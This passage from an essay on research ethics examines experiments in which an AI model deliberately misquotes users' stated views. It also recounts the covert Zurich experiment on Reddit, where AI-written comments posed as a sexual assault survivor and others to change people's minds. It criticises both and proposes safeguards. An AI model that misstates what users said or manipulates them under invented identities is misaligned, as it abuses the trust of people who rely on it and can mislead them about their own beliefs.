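1. The researchers explain that the summary contained statements she had not made and that chance chose which ones. They add that in similar studies people accepted about half of such changes, so she has no reason to feel foolish.
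2. They show her the original form, with each altered line next to the answer she gave.
3. They explain that false information about oneself can leave traces even after a correction, especially if one has given reasons for it. They show her the reasons she gave and ask which of them she would still give.
4. She writes down her present view in her own words.
5. She rates all twelve statements again.
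6. She chooses whether the researchers may keep her data. Her payment doesn't depend on the choice.
7. A week later, she rates the statements once more, without seeing any earlier numbers, and receives the explanation again.

The second step matters because the researchers have just admitted to misleading her. Seeing her own form on the screen is more convincing than their word that she put 80.

But nobody should push her back to 80, because she may have thought about freedom during the chat and found that she cares about it more than she had realised. She should know what she originally said and where the other answer came from, so that she can decide for herself. That is why she writes her view in words before she gives a number.

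Ratings collected straight after the debriefing are likely to make it look more effective than it was. Participants saw their original answers a few minutes earlier, and entering something close to them is the easiest way to show that the summary didn't fool them. Suppose that, before the debriefing, ratings in the group given altered summaries are 15 points closer to the altered answers than ratings in a control group given faithful summaries. The difference is 1 point straight after the debriefing and 5 points a week later. The researchers would then know that the debriefing had worked less well than it first seemed, and they should contact everyone in the altered group again. Without the later ratings, they would have reported that the debriefing removed almost all of the effect. For this comparison, the control group has to go through the same steps, including seeing their original answers.

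Some people leave a study halfway, as many did in the Argentine web survey. They will never learn what happened unless the program shows the explanation to anyone who closes the chat, or the researchers can reach them through the recruitment site. Withdrawals can also bias the results, since the people most annoyed by an alteration are all in the group that received one. A study should report how many people withdrew from each group.

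Offering withdrawal also means the researchers can't anonymize the data too early. If they cut the link between a person and her answers at the end of the chat, they can't delete those answers when she asks a week later, or measure her again.

### What changes when an assistant does it

The experimenter in the moral survey talked to each of the 160 participants and could see if somebody became upset. A company could alter summaries for far more people with one change to its software. If a company with 100 million users did this to one in a thousand of them, 100,000 people would see a false line. If about half accepted it, 50,000 would have approved something they never said, and even a rare bad reaction would affect somebody.

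Because they want help, people also tell assistants things they would not write on a survey form. A study participant has agreed to answer questions for a stranger's benefit, but a user who describes her marriage to an assistant is relying on it, and deliberately misquoting her abuses that reliance even if it does her no other harm. Many assistants keep notes about their users between conversations. An altered line could enter those notes and appear in later answers after the debriefing, so researchers have to delete it there as well.

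A company running such a study in a live product often can't tell who is typing. The exemption in the Common Rule covers only adults who can agree to take part, but the product may reach a fourteen-year-old or someone in crisis. Forms that ask for a date of birth or about distress won't identify all of these users. Recruiting people for a separate study solves much of this, because the researchers can check ages, ask about distress and limit the assistant to twelve statements they wrote.

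A company that pays for a test of its own product may not need a review board's approval. The Common Rule applies only where a federal agency is involved, and it defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A test meant only to improve a product may meet neither condition. Companies can voluntarily submit such tests to a board, but the public cannot count the tests they run without review.

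### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich studied AI persuasion on people who did not know they were taking part. The study didn't alter anyone's account of their own views, but it is relevant here because the dispute about it was about whether an important question and a low risk can make up for missing consent.

The study took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that it ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts. According to The Decoder, these accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments and received 137 "deltas", the mark a poster gives to a comment that changed their mind. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. The accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault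 survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence. They said that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before it appeared. They acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologised, but thought the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

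Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and rejected the idea that such manipulation was low-risk. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect they are arguing with bots. The moderators pointed out that nobody had asked them, although they often help researchers. They also noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone.

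The university at first defended its approval of the study. It formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal, and it told the moderators that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. Within days, Reddit's chief lawyer called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the company was considering legal action. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported a university statement that the researchers had since decided not to publish and that the university would review how it assesses such studies.

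The researchers' main argument has some force, because telling people which comments came from an AI would have spoiled the comparison, much as announcing an altered line would. But this justifies only hiding a detail from people who have agreed to join a study, not enrolling people who never agreed. The federal advisory committee considered a much milder case, in which researchers change the timing of a pedestrian signal and film how people cross. It concluded that even this would not qualify for the exemption unless the pedestrians had agreed beforehand.

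The false identities are even harder to defend. The researchers could have tested AI arguments without claiming that the writer had survived a sexual assault, and a user who had survived one herself might have confided in the supposed survivor. An altered summary is also a lie, but a participant can see her real answer a few minutes later, whereas a person who changed her mind because of an invented survivor may never have learned that the story was false.

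### Ways to avoid or reduce the deception

The American Psychological Association's code requires researchers who use deception to show that methods without it would not work. At least four alternatives are worth considering, and each has a different drawback.

| Alternative | What it can still measure | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| General advance consent to deception | Nearly everything in the protocol | Some of the participants' trust, and people who refuse |
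| Fictional or low-stakes items | Whether people notice changes to what they wrote | Evidence about opinions that matter to them |
| Openly announced error-spotting | How many changes people can find when they look | How many they overlook when they don't |
| Analysis of assistants' unprompted mistakes | Which real errors people let pass | Random assignment, and a choice of which errors people see |

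With general advance consent, the form could say that the researchers will mislead participants about one part of the study and explain it at the end. This makes people more suspicious, but perhaps not by much. In Marchant and colleagues' experiments, the effect of hinting at incompetence mostly wore off after the first altered round, and warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't reduce its influence. Researchers can measure the added suspicion by giving half of the participants a milder sentence, such as a promise to explain some aspects of the study later. The remaining objection is that general consent to being misled doesn't cover being misled about one's own values.

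Fictional items avoid that objection, because a false belief about something invented harms nobody. Participants could rate the laws of an invented country, or describe the habits of a character they have made up, and the assistant could then alter their answers. But people have no long-held views about such things, so the results would probably resemble the findings on strangers' faces more than people's reactions to altered accounts of their own priorities.

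Researchers can avoid deception by telling participants that the summaries may contain errors and asking them to find them. A company could use this method to compare two layouts, for instance to see whether people find more errors when the original words appear beside the summary. If people miss many errors even when searching for them, the layout is unlikely to protect people who aren't searching. A good result is less informative about ordinary use, where people may not be looking for errors.

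The last alternative is to find mistakes that assistants have already made. With users' consent, researchers could compare what users wrote about themselves with how the assistant restated it, and check whether the users corrected the errors. This is the only one of the four alternatives that measures ordinary use, and it would also show which errors are common. It can't isolate causes well, because assistants probably make more mistakes when users are vague, and vague users may also be less likely to object. It also needs large samples. If one restated opinion in 50 is wrong and each user has five opinions restated, 1,000 users will provide about 100 errors.

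It also puts people's privacy at risk. The Common Rule doesn't cover information that researchers can't readily trace to a person, but the Congressional Research Service notes concerns that AI is making it easier to re-identify people from such data. A long conversation about someone's life is hard to anonymize in any case. Researchers who find a serious mistake while the user is still relying on it should tell her, even if that ends the observation.

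### Whether to run these studies at all

The best reason for running these studies is that assistants already change what people say when summarizing it, without consent, debriefing or an original form to go back to. A study with 120 people in each group could show how often such changes pass unnoticed and whether a different layout would help. Unlike ordinary users, participants would learn the truth the same day. Researchers are unlikely to settle whether a false "You said" changes people's opinions by studying only the mistakes assistants make unprompted, because that requires giving similar people different summaries.

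Researchers would be giving participants false beliefs about themselves without good evidence that they could later correct those beliefs. The findings could also help someone deceive users by showing which changes to their statements they are least likely to notice. US regulations tell review boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, so researchers have to weigh the risk of such misuse themselves.

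A study is easier to justify when it is small and separate from any product, the participants are adults who have agreed to be misled, and the repair procedure has worked in a pilot, which could start with fictional items. Altering the summaries of unsuspecting users in a live product is much harder to justify, because a company can recruit volunteers for the same test and study its assistant's real mistakes with its users' permission.

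Even in a careful study, researchers should leave some kinds of self-description alone:

- **Thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and accounts of abuse.** A false line could deepen someone's distress or convince her that nobody is listening, and the debriefing might come too late.
- **Symptoms, medicines and allergies.** In the Maastricht experiments, students who missed an altered symptom rating reported more of that symptom at a retest. Someone who has come to an assistant because she is worried about her health could act on the error.
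- **What a person has refused or agreed to.** This includes medical treatment, sex and the use of her data. Other people may rely on the altered statement.
- **Real testimony.** The studies of altered witness statements used a filmed assault. With a real crime, an error could end up in evidence.
- **Sexual orientation, gender identity and religious faith.** McKay and colleagues did manipulate religious attitudes, so such studies are possible, but some people have struggled over these matters for years or hide them from their families.
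- **Anything that leaves the study before the debriefing.** A job application, a dating profile or the assistant's own notes about the user can carry the altered line to places where the researchers can't correct it.
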